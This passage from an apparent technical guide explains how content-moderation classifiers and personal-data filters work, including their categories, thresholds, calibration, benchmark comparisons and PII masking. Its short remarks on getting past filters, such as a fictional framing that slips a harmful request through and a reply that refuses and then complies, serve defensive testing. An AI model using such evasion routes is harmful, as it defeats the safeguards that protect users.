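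Checking only the customer's message avoids generating replies to blocked requests, but the filter may miss a disguised request. If a story about a fictional hacker gets past it and the model writes out a working attack, a check on the reply can still detect the attack. If the filter checks only the reply, the shop won't learn that a customer wrote about suicide when the assistant answers with a cheerful note about delivery times.

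### Reading scores from OpenAI's moderation service

OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for a free classification service, lists 13 categories. The table groups them by subject.

| Categories | What they cover | Images? |
|---|---|---|
| `harassment`, `harassment/threatening` | Harassing language towards anyone; the same with violence or serious harm | No |
| `hate`, `hate/threatening` | Hate based on a listed characteristic; the same with violence or serious harm | No |
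| `illicit`, `illicit/violent` | Advice on illicit acts; the same with references to violence or getting a weapon | No |
| `self-harm`, `self-harm/intent`, `self-harm/instructions` | Promoting or depicting self-harm; a speaker's own acts or plans; encouragement or methods | Yes |
| `sexual`, `sexual/minors` | Content meant to arouse, or that promotes sexual services; sexual content involving anyone under 18 | Only `sexual` |
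| `violence`, `violence/graphic` | Depictions of death, violence or injury; the same in graphic detail | Yes |

Content is classed as hate rather than harassment when it attacks people based on race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status or caste. OpenAI gives chess players as an example of a group outside this list, so "Chess players are vermin" is harassment, while the same sentence about a nationality is hate. An insult to one courier is also harassment, unless it attacks a characteristic on the list.

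For each category, the service returns a score from 0 to 1 and a true-or-false flag. It also returns an overall flag. OpenAI shows the result for a frame from a war film:

| Category | Score | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| `violence` | 0.86 | true |
| `violence/graphic` | 0.38 | false |
| All the others | Below 0.01 | false |

The overall flag is true because one category is true. Each score measures the model's confidence that the image belongs in a category, not how severe the content is. The 0.86 therefore means that the frame very probably depicts violence, and the 0.38 means that the model rated graphic detail as possible but unlikely. The flag is correct, since a battle scene does depict violence, but that doesn't settle whether a website should block the picture. A cinema's website, for example, would have no reason to block it.

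A program can also request scores along with a generated reply, and OpenAI then scores both the input and the output. The main model writes its reply regardless of the scores, so the program has to check them before showing the reply. The scoring covers the arguments that an agent passes to its tools and the text the tools return, but not the tools' names or descriptions. Like AWS, OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its classifier, so policies based on particular scores may need adjusting.

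### Severity levels in Microsoft's filter

Microsoft's cloud filter grades how harmful a text is on the four levels described earlier, from safe to high. Microsoft's *Harm categories in Azure AI Content Safety* describes a finer underlying scale for text, from 0 to 7, which the service can reduce to 0, 2, 4 and 6 by merging neighbouring levels.

Raising the threshold on a confidence score stops the filter from flagging doubtful cases, including those that would be serious if real, while raising it on a severity score stops the filter from flagging mild cases, even clear ones. A developer who wants to allow rude jokes but block calls for violence therefore needs severity levels or a separate category for threats. Raising the threshold on OpenAI's `harassment` score, which measures confidence, would be a poor substitute.

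In its published examples, Microsoft grades "I hate you! You are so stupid." as low in its hate and fairness category, which includes bullying. OpenAI would count it as harassment. Microsoft grades "Old people should not be hired to work, especially with computers" as medium in the same category, but age is not on OpenAI's list, so by OpenAI's definition the sentence is harassment at most. If a developer switches suppliers and keeps a rule for "hate", the rule will therefore apply to different content.

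A filter set to block even low-level content can block text that seems harmless. Microsoft's example of low-level sexual content is a customer's praise for soft pyjamas with a built-in bra that make the wearer feel sexy, which a clothes shop would gladly publish. Microsoft's example of low-level self-harm content is a person asking for advice after a friend's suicide.

Developers should also be careful with the threshold labels in Microsoft's table, which contradict the behaviour it describes. The low threshold blocks the most, because it flags content of low, medium and high severity, but the table labels it the least restrictive and the high threshold the most restrictive.

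### Attaching an action to each category

A flag has no effect until the surrounding program acts on it. OpenAI suggests filtering flagged content, sending it to a person for review, or acting against accounts that keep submitting it. It tells developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block.

The right action depends on who wrote the text. Suppose a customer writes "The kettle burst and scalded my daughter's arm". This describes a physical injury, so it fits OpenAI's definition of violence, and blocking it would be the worst thing the shop could do. The shop's rules might be:

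| Category | In a customer's message | In the assistant's reply |
|---|---|---|
| `harassment` | Answer the complaint and log the flag | Block, and pass the conversation to staff |
| `harassment/threatening`, `hate/threatening` | Alert a manager | Block, and alert the developers |
| `self-harm/intent` | Show crisis-line details and alert a trained person | Hold for a trained person |
| `violence` | Send to the product-safety team | Hold for staff |
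| `illicit` | Answer, but check the reply | Block |

Separate rules also make mistakes easier to correct. If staff find that the `violence` flag mostly catches reports of faulty kettles, they can change what happens to those messages without weakening the rule on threats.

### Three hard texts

Three short texts show how much depends on the definitions:

- A news report states that a councillor shouted a racial slur at a family, and prints the slur.
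- A novel contains the sentence "The guard fell with Mara's knife in his neck".
- An assistant replies "I can't help you build a bomb".

The table applies each supplier's written definitions literally. A trained classifier may still decide otherwise.

| | Quoted slur | Violent scene | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's service | Not hate, if the report neither expresses nor promotes it | Violence | No violation, but may trigger a flag |
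| Microsoft's filter | Low | Low | No explicit rule |
| Llama Guard | Unclear, since the definition has no exception for quotations | Safe, unless it encourages or excuses the crime | Safe |
| Qwen3Guard | Unclear, since the definition simply lists hate speech and offensive language | Violent | Safe, and also marked as a refusal |

Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard differ most in how they treat violence in fiction, such as a novel. Llama Guard's violent crimes category covers content that enables, encourages or excuses such crimes. Qwen3Guard's category covers instructions for violence and depictions of it. Someone building a writing assistant could use Llama Guard's definition as it is, but would have to ignore or rewrite Qwen3Guard's.

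A filter's rules can make exceptions for quoted hate speech and some depictions of violence. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of OpenAI's classifier, whose labelling rules permitted hate speech quoted for commentary and neutral depictions of violence in context. Microsoft rates slurs quoted directly in the media, and fictional violence without glorification, as low severity, so both pass at the default medium threshold.

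A harmless refusal can contain a phrase such as "build a bomb", and OpenAI warns that refusals can trigger a flag for this reason. GLiGuard addresses this with a fixed rule that treats a reply as safe if the model detects a refusal. The rule is risky when a reply refuses and then complies, as in "I can't help with that, but here is how a character in a novel might do it". If GLiGuard classes the whole reply as a refusal, the rule marks it safe even if the model correctly judged the second half harmful.

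*Model-Dependent Moderation*, by Fasching and Lelkes, compared seven moderation systems on the same artificial sentences about different groups and found that the verdict depended heavily on the choice of system. According to a summary by the Annenberg School for Communication, the systems agreed more about race, gender and sexual orientation than about groups defined by education, interests or class. This may be partly because hate-speech definitions such as OpenAI's list the first three characteristics but not the others.

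Majumdar and colleagues found that two models disagreed even when they received the same policy. When one model labelled a post rude and the other labelled it safe, the first tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the second the exceptions. The shop can use such cases to find where its policy needs another example.

### Where training data come from

A classifier learns its categories from labelled examples, but harmful examples are rare in ordinary traffic. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of a sample of user prompts, so someone labelling 10,000 random prompts would find about four. They used active learning, in which an existing classifier helps choose what people label next. Staff labelled random texts, texts with high scores, and texts with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. In one experiment, 3.09% of the texts chosen this way were hateful,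 compared with 0.17% of random ones.

People also label inconsistently. Markov and colleagues held regular sessions on disputed cases and rewrote the labelling instructions afterwards. To find remaining errors, they split the data in two, trained a model on each half, and used each model to check the half it had not seen. They audited a sample of the disagreements between model and label, and relabelled all the disagreements if more than 30% of the sampled labels were wrong.

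Newer projects generate much of their data with language models. Qwen3Guard's training set has 1.19 million examples, some written by people and some synthetic. The Qwen team paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of similar form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier wouldn't learn to associate the word "make" with unsafe prompts. They generated unsafe replies with models that had no safety training, because safety-trained models rarely produce any.

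For *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a dataset covering finance, medicine and law, where technical language can disguise harmful requests. Their example is a request for ways to obscure "haircuts", which in finance are reductions in an asset's stated value to allow for risk. They collected 2,646 technical terms, had a model write harmful prompts about them, and added harmless prompts on the same subjects. Three models from different companies then assigned a harm category to each example, and the researchers kept only the examples on which at least two models agreed.

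Labelling examples with models is much cheaper than hiring experts to label everything, but the classifier inherits any mistake that the models share. Choi and colleagues therefore had experts label the 2,275 test examples. Discarding disputed examples also probably removes some of the borderline cases that a filter most needs in its training data.

### Bias against named groups

A classifier can become biased even if every label is correct. Markov and colleagues found 21 training examples containing the phrase "all immigrants", 17 of them hateful. A classifier that treats the phrase itself as a sign of hate labels 81% of those examples correctly, so training reinforces the shortcut. It then wrongly flags sentences like "Threatening to kill all immigrants will get you thrown in jail". The classifier Markov and colleagues built sometimes flagged the phrase on its own, and an earlier version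 classed "black women." as hateful with high confidence.

The people most affected by false positives are often those the filter is supposed to protect. Sen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* that these errors can penalise people who report hate or protest against it. At the shop, a customer who writes "Your driver made a joke about Muslims and I want to complain" might receive an automatic warning about hate speech.

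To stop its classifier from relying on single words such as "black" or "selfish", OpenAI generated sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". The sentence is hateful if the subject is a real group and safe if it is an object such as "black blanket", so the classifier has to learn that the combination of a group and an insult matters. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the average area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. AUPRC summarises precision across all levels of recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

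The gain shows that the classifier got better at finding hate in OpenAI's traffic, but not how much less often it flagged harmless sentences about particular groups. Markov and colleagues wrote only that the data reduced this bias to some degree. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) repeats these figures for the earlier version and warns that the company's current models may still be biased.

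The published template is also weak because every sentence about a real group is an insult. A developer who copies the method should add harmless sentences about the same groups, such as "Latino customers opened the first shop", or the group's name will still predict hate. Real examples helped more than templates. When Markov and colleagues added 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's traffic, the score for hateful content rose from 0.551 to 0.843.

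A business that buys its filter can't change the training data, but it can test for this kind of bias. The shop could take 50 ordinary messages, such as "I'm a deaf customer and I'd like to return this kettle", and run each one through the filter again, replacing "deaf" with "Muslim", "gay", "Black", "Polish" and "new" in turn. The request is the same each time, so any large difference in the hate score comes from the name of the group.

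## Choosing a filter's threshold and measuring its errors

If a filter returns scores, the developer has to choose a threshold. Suppose the shop runs ten old messages through its harassment filter. Staff have marked four of them as abusive, and these score 0.97, 0.91, 0.72 and 0.33. The six acceptable messages score 0.84, 0.55, 0.41, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. No threshold separates the two groups, so the shop has to choose which mistakes it prefers:

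| Threshold | Messages flagged | Abusive messages among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 7 | 4 | 57% | 100% |

Lowering the threshold keeps every existing flag and can add new ones, some on abusive messages that the filter previously missed and some on acceptable messages.

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and AUPRC is the area under that curve. A common way to compute it is to go down the list from the highest score, note the precision at each abusive message, and average those precisions. Here that gives (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4 + 4/7) / 4, or 0.83. On a large set with the same mix, random scores would give about 0.4, because four in ten messages are abusive.

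OpenAI publishes the AUPRC of its moderation service for each category. It is 0.95 for sexual content, 0.79 for hate and 0.64 for threatening harassment. These tests date from September 2024 and do not cover newer datasets. The gaps may partly reflect how common each category was in the test data, because a random classifier scores lower on rare categories. OpenAI does not publish those frequencies. Even so, a developer who applies one threshold to every category should expect very different error rates across them.

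The Polish filter Bielik Guard shows the trade-off in a real product. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version was too sensitive to texts about crime, so the developers corrected its threshold for that category. On 3,000 ordinary prompts, the smaller model's false positive rate (the share of permitted texts that it flags) fell from 1.20% to 0.63%. Its recall also fell, from 70% to 56%, on a set of 520 toxic prompts, nearly all about crime. The paper attributes the whole difference to the threshold, but a ranking measure that doesn't depend on the threshold also changed slightly.

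### When harmful texts are rare

Suppose the shop's assistant writes a million replies, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. A filter with 84% recall catches 840 of the harmful replies and misses 160. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless replies. Only 840 of its 10,830 flags are correct, so its precision is about 8%. Staff who spend a minute on each flag will need about 180 hours to review them all, including 14 hours on harmful replies.

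The general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of texts that are harmful, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false positive rate. When $\pi$ is small, the harmless texts so outnumber the harmful ones that even a low $f$ produces most of the flags.

The shop can raise the threshold. Suppose this cuts the false positive rate to 0.1% and the recall to 60%:

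| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies caught | 840 | 600 |
| Harmful replies missed | 160 | 400 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| Precision | 8% | 38% |
| Review time at one minute per flag | 180 hours | 27 hours |

The higher threshold saves 153 hours of work and lets 240 more harmful replies through.

A vendor may report precision measured on a test set in which half the texts are harmful. On such a set, the filter with 84% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 99%. Recall and the false positive rate are better figures to ask for because they don't depend on the proportion of harmful texts, though both still change with how difficult the texts are to classify.

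Wróbel and colleagues measured precision on real traffic. They ran several filters on the 3,000 Polish prompts and had people check every flag against the definitions of the filter that raised it. Bielik Guard's smaller model had a precision of 78%, compared with 14% for Llama Guard 3 8B and 11% for the smallest Qwen3Guard model. The result favours the team's own product, Bielik Guard, and they reported no recall figures because nobody labelled the prompts that every filter passed. Still, the result shows that most of a well-known filter's flags can be wrong by its own definitions.

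Majumdar and colleagues found a similar problem on Bluesky. Human reviewers flagged 2.4% of random posts, while several general-purpose models flagged 20% to 55% when their prompts contained examples of past decisions. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, nearly all the models flagged over 90%. A developer who tested only on those posts would have seen high recall and missed the false positives.

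### Choosing between the two kinds of mistake

One way to set a threshold is to decide how many false positives are as bad as one miss. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, uses a formula for the expected cost per text, which in slightly different notation is

$$R = (1-\pi) f + \pi c m$$

where $m$ is the share of harmful texts that the filter misses and $c$ is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false positive. For the million replies, the total cost is $9{,}990 + 160c$ at the lower threshold and $999 + 400c$ at the higher one. The two are equal when $c$ is about 37. If the shop would rather review 50 harmless replies than let one harmful reply through, it should use the lower threshold.

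The value of $c$ depends on the category and on what happens after a flag. A missed threat is worse than a missed insult. A false positive takes a minute of staff time if the program only queues the reply for review, but it may drive a customer away if the program blocks the reply.

Given a few hundred labelled texts, a program can try every threshold and keep the best. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes this for a guard model that scores risk from 0 to 100. The default choice is the threshold with the highest F1, but a team that has chosen a value for $c$ should instead use the threshold with the lowest $R$, calculated with the $\pi$ of its real traffic.

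If staff time is fixed, the shop can instead set a limit on false positives and choose the filter with the highest recall within that limit. This can change which filter wins. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, compared their own classifier with seven open models on 7,533 requests and replies. On requests, the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash almost matched their classifier's F1, with 88.5% against 88.8%. The recall figures tell a different story:

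| Limit on safe requests flagged | Iris Content Guard | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.6% | 87.3% |
| 5% | 78.6% | 46.6% |

DeepSeek's recall nearly halves when its false positive rate is held below 5%, because its scores cluster near 0 and 1. Its normal verdict flags 8.6% of safe requests, and getting below 5% requires raising the threshold into a dense group of high scores, which removes many correct flags along with the wrong ones. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, a reasoning guard with 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. When false positives were limited to 1%, that guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

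Even a 5% limit on false positives is loose when harm is rare. Ovalle and colleagues' classifier caught 93.2% of harmful replies at that limit. At the same rates, it would catch 932 of the shop's 1,000 harmful replies but wrongly flag about 50,000 others, so its precision would be 2%.

### Whether a score of 0.9 means 90%

A filter is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 90% of the texts it scores at 0.9 really are forbidden. Calibration makes the choice of threshold simple. If a text has probability $p$ of being harmful, passing it has an expected cost of $pc$ and flagging it has an expected cost of $1-p$. The filter should therefore flag the text when

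$$p > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

With $c = 9$ the threshold is 0.1, and with $c = 37$ it is about 0.026. Both are far below the usual default of 0.5, which is right only if the two mistakes are equally bad.

Many filters are overconfident. Hu tested six general-purpose models as moderators on seven public collections, taking about 200 texts from each, half of them harmful. On average, the models' confidence was 94% and their accuracy was 74%. The standard measure of this gap is the expected calibration error. It is calculated by grouping verdicts by confidence, finding the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging those differences, weighted by group size.

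Temperature scaling often reduces the calibration error. It divides the number $s$ behind each score by a constant $T$ before converting it into a probability. For example, $s = 3$ normally gives a score of 0.95, but with $T = 3$ it gives 0.73. Hu fitted one $T$ per model, with values from 2.7 to 9.0, and reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The scores keep their order, so the AUPRC doesn't change. Verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 don't change either, but a developer who uses any other threshold has to convert it as well to keep the same verdicts.

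Because AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores, it can't reveal bad calibration. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard had a high AUPRC but also a relatively large share of wrong verdicts at over 90% confidence.

A threshold that works on one kind of text may also fail on another. An early version of the Polish classifier in *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) gave self-harm texts an average score of 0.81 on familiar data but only 0.27 on unfamiliar prompts. It still ranked self-harm texts well above others on the unfamiliar prompts, but a threshold of 0.5 would have missed many of the self-harm texts.

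Górski and colleagues then fitted new thresholds for a later version on the unfamiliar set, in which 505 of 520 prompts concerned crime. Because the set contained almost no safe texts, false positives had little effect on the fit. The threshold for crime fell to 0.025, and the classifier flagged every safe text as criminal. Refitting on a balanced set reduced the share of safe texts flagged to 5.5%, but the average F1 across categories on the unfamiliar prompts dropped from 0.70 to 0.50. They published both results and concluded that only the second setting was fit for use.

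Scores can also help decide which verdicts people should review. When Hu simulated sending the least confident half of each model's verdicts to reviewers, the average error rate on the rest fell from 26% to 15%. The benefit depends on whether the model is less confident when it is wrong. For one model, OLMo-2-7B, a quarter of the remaining verdicts were still wrong.

### What the published comparisons found

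In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) ran 14 guard models on 79,331 English prompts and ranked them by recall. Qwen3Guard's 4-billion-parameter version came first with 83.97%. Some larger models did much worse. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, missed two-thirds of the unsafe prompts, and the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard missed 75%. Threats were the hardest category, with an average recall of 43%, compared with 78% for suicide and self-harm.

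Ranking by recall favors models that flag a lot. Harsh and colleagues' counts imply that the top-ranked model also flagged about 46% of the safe prompts. Many of those prompts were borderline, so the rate on a shop's ordinary messages would probably be lower, but 46% is far higher than the 1% in the example above.

In Hu's study, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless texts and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of harmless texts and missed 54% of harmful ones. On average, the four specialised guard models raised fewer false alarms than the general models, but one of them, ShieldGemma, missed half the harmful texts. Hu links this to that model's policy, which covers only four types of harm.

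Filters with similar scores for detecting harm can also differ in how often they flag harmless texts that sound dangerous. *Exstill* (2026) compares its guard model with a Qwen3Guard model that detects harm about equally well. The new model flagged 9.8% of harmless prompts written to sound harmful, less than half the Qwen model's rate.

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which Artificial Analysis produced in partnership with NVIDIA, compares filters on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. NVIDIA makes some of the filters, though Artificial Analysis states that it did the analysis independently. The comparison reports the share of unsafe prompts caught separately from the share of safe prompts allowed. Artificial Analysis concludes that no single guardrail is best, and suggests favouring permissive filters for consumer chat and creative tools, and restrictive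 ones for clinical tools and child safety. The headline score weights the three datasets equally, so the 450 prompts of XSTest, a set built to expose false alarms, count as much as 5,083 real user prompts.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on the harder task of applying several policies at once, counting a text as correct only if the model's verdict was right under every policy. The larger version was right on 46.3% of texts and the smaller on 43.6%. These figures understate accuracy on a single policy. For example, a model that was 93% accurate on each of ten policies, with independent mistakes, would get all ten right on only 48% of texts. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so readers can't calculate single-policy accuracy.

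### Why the rankings disagree

The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model has had very different results in different tests:

| Test | F1 |
|---|---|
| Harsh and colleagues' prompts | 38.0% |
| Ovalle and colleagues' requests | 76.5% |
| ToxicChat, as tested by OpenAI | 79.9% |
| OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | 82.9% |

Some of the disagreement comes from the labels. Harsh and colleagues took about 85% of their prompts from a collection with automatic toxicity scores, and counted a prompt as unsafe if its score was above 0.5. Raising that cut-off to 0.7 would lower the top model's precision from 69% to 34% without changing any of its verdicts. Ovalle and colleagues had two language models check the labels of ten public test sets against their own safety policy, and both models disagreed with the label on about 16% of the items.

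A filter's categories matter as much. Llama Guard has no category for profanity, so it is unsurprising that it caught only 12% of the profane prompts in Harsh and colleagues' test. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails on risks from eight fields. Microsoft's filter has no category for financial risks such as fraud and insider trading, and it scored an F1 of zero on them. IBM's Granite Guardian scored up to 90% on the same texts. That result matters to a bank, but it doesn't measure how well Microsoft's filter detects hate.

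For models that take a written policy, the result also depends on who wrote the policy. Artificial Analysis wrote one broad policy for gpt-oss-safeguard and used it on all three datasets, so its result applies to the model with that policy. The layout of the prompt can also matter. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", two of the four models tested switched, on some datasets, between mostly raising false alarms and mostly missing harm.

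Finally, a ranking depends on the threshold used for each model. Qwen3Guard labels some texts controversial, and Harsh and colleagues counted those as unsafe. Counting them as safe would have cut the model's recall from 84% to 47%, dropping it from first place to tenth, but raised its precision from 69% to 89%. The shop can use either setting, so it can't judge from either rank whether the model is suitable.

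### When someone is trying to get past the filter

All these error rates are averages over a fixed collection of texts, whereas an attacker looks for the texts that the filter misses. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the loss this causes. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that an attacker is behind a given use of the system, $\sigma$ the probability that the attacker then obtains a forbidden output that the filter passes, and $\lambda$ the least that such an output costs. If no loss is negative, then

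$$\text{expected loss per use} \ge \alpha\sigma\lambda$$

Suppose one use in 10,000 is an attack, half the attacks succeed, and each success costs the shop at least £5,000. The expected loss is at least 25p per use, or £250,000 over a million uses. Even an average error of one mistake per million ordinary messages would not lower this minimum, because ordinary customers may never write anything like the attacker's message.

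The shop therefore can't estimate $\sigma$ from ordinary traffic. It needs testers who try to get past the filter, and even if they fail, others might still succeed. Kang and colleagues found that all 19 guardrails in their study remained vulnerable to deliberate evasion. The shop can also reduce the other two factors. For example, closing accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter lowers $\alpha$, and capping refunds lowers $\lambda$.

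### A test plan

Published comparisons can help the shop draw up a shortlist, but it has to measure the error rates itself:

1. Sample the product's own traffic and have two people label each text according to the written policy. The share of texts that a filter blocks is no substitute, because, as *Persona Guardrail* (2026) points out, estimating error rates requires examples with known labels. Sample flagged and unflagged texts separately. A few hundred flagged texts are enough to estimate precision, but misses are much harder to find. If staff read 3,000 random unflagged replies and find nothing harmful, the true rate could still be about 0.1%. In the example of a million replies, that would mean nearly 1,000 misses, more than the 840 that the filter catches. It is more efficient to take extra samples from scores just below the threshold, then weight the results by the number of texts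 in each range of scores.

2. Test each language separately. *PL-Guard* (2025) reports that multilingual filters not adapted to Polish did worse than smaller classifiers trained on Polish data.

3. Test each category separately, with at least 100 forbidden examples in each. If the filter catches 84 of 100, its true recall is probably between 76% and 90%. If it catches 17 of 20, the range is 64% to 95%, which is too wide to be much use. Add harmless texts that resemble each category, such as "I could murder a cup of tea". Reword some examples without changing their meaning, since *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) shows that this can change a guard model's score considerably.

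4. Choose the thresholds on one half of the labelled texts and measure the errors on the other half. Both halves need plenty of safe texts, or the thresholds may end up as low as the one for crime in Górski and colleagues' first attempt.

5. Collect fresh samples every few months, because customers and products change. Private samples are also safer than public test sets, which may have leaked into a model's training data. Górski and colleagues had to discard one public test because 899 of its 900 texts were in their own training set.

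6. Keep a fixed set of labelled texts and run it again after every update to the filter or the main model, then refit the temperature and thresholds if the scores have moved. If the supplier updates the filter automatically, run the set every week as well.

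## Finding and masking personal data

The shop's assistant must not reveal one customer's personal data to another. A fixed rule can check the format of a card number, but no rule about characters can determine whether "Jordan" is a customer, a country or a brand of trainers. Most tools for finding personal data therefore combine fixed rules with trained classifiers.

### What a checksum can establish

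The last digit of a card number is a check digit, which the issuer calculates from the others with the Luhn formula. To test 4111 1111 1111 1111, a program does the following:

1. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. Here the 4 becomes 8 and seven of the 1s become 2s.
2. It adds all the digits, including the eight 1s that it left alone: 8 + 14 + 8 = 30.
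3. It accepts the number if the total is divisible by 10, as 30 is.

Hans Peter Luhn of IBM devised the Luhn checksum to catch typing mistakes. Changing any single digit makes the test fail, and so does swapping two neighbouring digits, unless they are 0 and 9. The test is less reliable for identifying card numbers, because other numbering systems use the same formula. For example, the 15-digit serial numbers of mobile phones all pass, so a rule that tests only length and checksum will flag a customer who quotes one.

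Microsoft's *Credit card number*, a page about its data-protection service Purview, describes a rule that looks for 14 to 19 digits that pass the Luhn test but skips numbers reserved for testing. Developers who test a card filter with a standard test number, such as 4111 1111 1111 1111, may therefore wrongly conclude that it is broken.

*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, Cisco, 2026) defines a card number by its context instead of by the Luhn test. "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111" contains no card number under this definition, although the digits pass the test. "My credit card number is 1234-5678-9012-3456" does contain one, although the digits fail because their Luhn total, 64, isn't a multiple of 10. This makes sense for privacy, since a customer who mistypes one digit has still revealed the other fifteen. A payment form needs to reject numbers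 that fail the test, because it can't charge a mistyped card.

### Patterns with context words

The simplest detectors search for patterns and then check the words nearby. Presidio, a free toolkit that Microsoft originally developed, contains dozens of such rules. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists the method for each type of data. Presidio detects card numbers using a pattern and a checksum, British NHS numbers using a pattern, a checksum and nearby words, and National Insurance numbers using only a pattern and nearby words.

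Microsoft's *Example 6*, a tutorial on context words, shows how the scoring works for American zip codes. The pattern is five digits, optionally followed by a hyphen and four more. So many other numbers match it that the developer gives it a score of only 0.01. If "zip" appears nearby, Presidio adds 0.35, then raises the result to 0.4 if it is lower. "My zip code is 90210" therefore scores 0.4. The calling program can also supply context that isn't in the text, such as the name of the database column it came from.

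Context words are only a rough guide to what a number means. "The zip broke on the bag in order 90210" also contains "zip", so the order number would get the same boost.

### Recognising names

Names have no pattern to search for, so Presidio finds them with named-entity recognition, in which a trained model marks the people, places and organisations in a text. The model can learn that "Morgan" is probably a person in "Morgan rang me" and a company in "shares in Morgan fell".

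Not every name needs protection. If a customer asks for "the kettle Jamie Oliver uses", a name recogniser will correctly mark a person, but masking the name would make the request harder for the assistant to interpret. Conversely, a description such as "the only dentist in our village" can identify someone without a name. *CAMP* (2026), a paper on multi-turn conversations, notes that recognisers and patterns work well on neatly formatted data but are weaker on such implicit identifiers. It also classes Presidio and three newer systems as working one turn at a time, so they can miss identifying details spread across messages, such as a job in one, a village in the next and an age in a third.

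### How Privacy Filter works

OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a token classifier, which gives every token in a text a label. According to *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi et al., 2026), OpenAI made it from a small generative language model by replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that predicts labels, and by letting the model use the 128 tokens on each side of a token instead of only earlier ones. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for each token, so it can run on a laptop, and a business can mask personal data before sending text anywhere.

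The model has eight categories:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| `private_person` | Names, usernames and handles of private people |
| `private_address` | Locations and addresses associated with a private person |
| `private_email` | Personal email addresses |
| `private_phone` | Phone numbers associated with a private person |
| `private_url` | Web or IP addresses that identify a private person or are meant for a private audience |
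| `private_date` | Birth dates and other dates that identify a private person |
| `account_number` | Card, bank and other account numbers |
| `secret` | Passwords, keys and other credentials |

Suppose the text is "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St." The filter works in three steps:

1. In a single pass over the text, the model gives each token 33 scores. One is for background text that needs no masking. The other 32 combine the eight categories with four positions in a span, meaning an unbroken stretch of text: its beginning, its inside, its end, or a span of only one token.
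2. A decoder chooses one tag for each token so that the tags form complete spans. If we treat each word as one token, the correct result is:

| Ben | Morgan | lives | at | 12 | 3rd | St. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| person, begin | person, end | background | background | address, begin | address, inside | address, end |

3. The program converts the tags into spans with a category, a start and an end. It can then produce "<PRIVATE_PERSON> lives at <PRIVATE_ADDRESS>".

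The decoder is necessary because the most probable tag for a token may not fit the tags around it. Suppose the model gives "Ben" a probability of 0.50 of being a one-token name and 0.45 of beginning a longer one, and gives "Morgan" 0.80 for the end of a name and 0.10 for background. Taking the top tag for each token would mark "Ben" as a complete name and "Morgan" as the end of a name with no beginning. The decoder compares only valid sequences. A beginning followed by an end scores 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.36, while a one-token name followed by background scores 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05. It therefore masks the full name instead of leaving "Morgan" visible.

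The real decoder also adds a score for each move from one tag to the next. Developers can adjust these scores to make spans longer and more frequent, which raises recall, or shorter and less frequent, which raises precision. But they can't add a category or change a definition without training the model further.

### Private or public, and how the filter tells

Privacy Filter is supposed to mask details of private people and leave public information alone. This would suit the shop, whose replies should include its own helpline number. Hsu and Berlin think each application should decide which phone numbers matter, so their detector flags businesses' numbers too.

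The distinction is hard to draw even in a demonstration. OpenAI illustrates the filter with a work email that says a product launch "is scheduled for September 18, 2026". The filter masks this date, although a launch date doesn't identify a private person under the filter's own definition. It also labels a project file number as an account number. Neither mistake exposes anyone, but the recipient of the masked email can't tell when the launch is.

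De Bourcy and colleagues measured how much the model depends on nearby clues by testing it on about 1,200 short English texts of each of three kinds. The share of personal data that it found was:

| | Clue before the data | Clue after the data | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers | 92% | 57% | 32% |
| Private dates | 89% | 50% | 22% |
| Email addresses | 100% | 97% | 96% |
| All categories | 86% | 71% | 58% |

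An email address is recognisable without context, but a phone number on its own is only a string of digits. A personal-data filter therefore needs to see the previous turn as much as a harmful-content filter does. Without it, the filter will probably miss a phone number when a customer replies with only "0113 496 0123". For the same reason, the shop should include the field's name when it checks a value from a JSON record.

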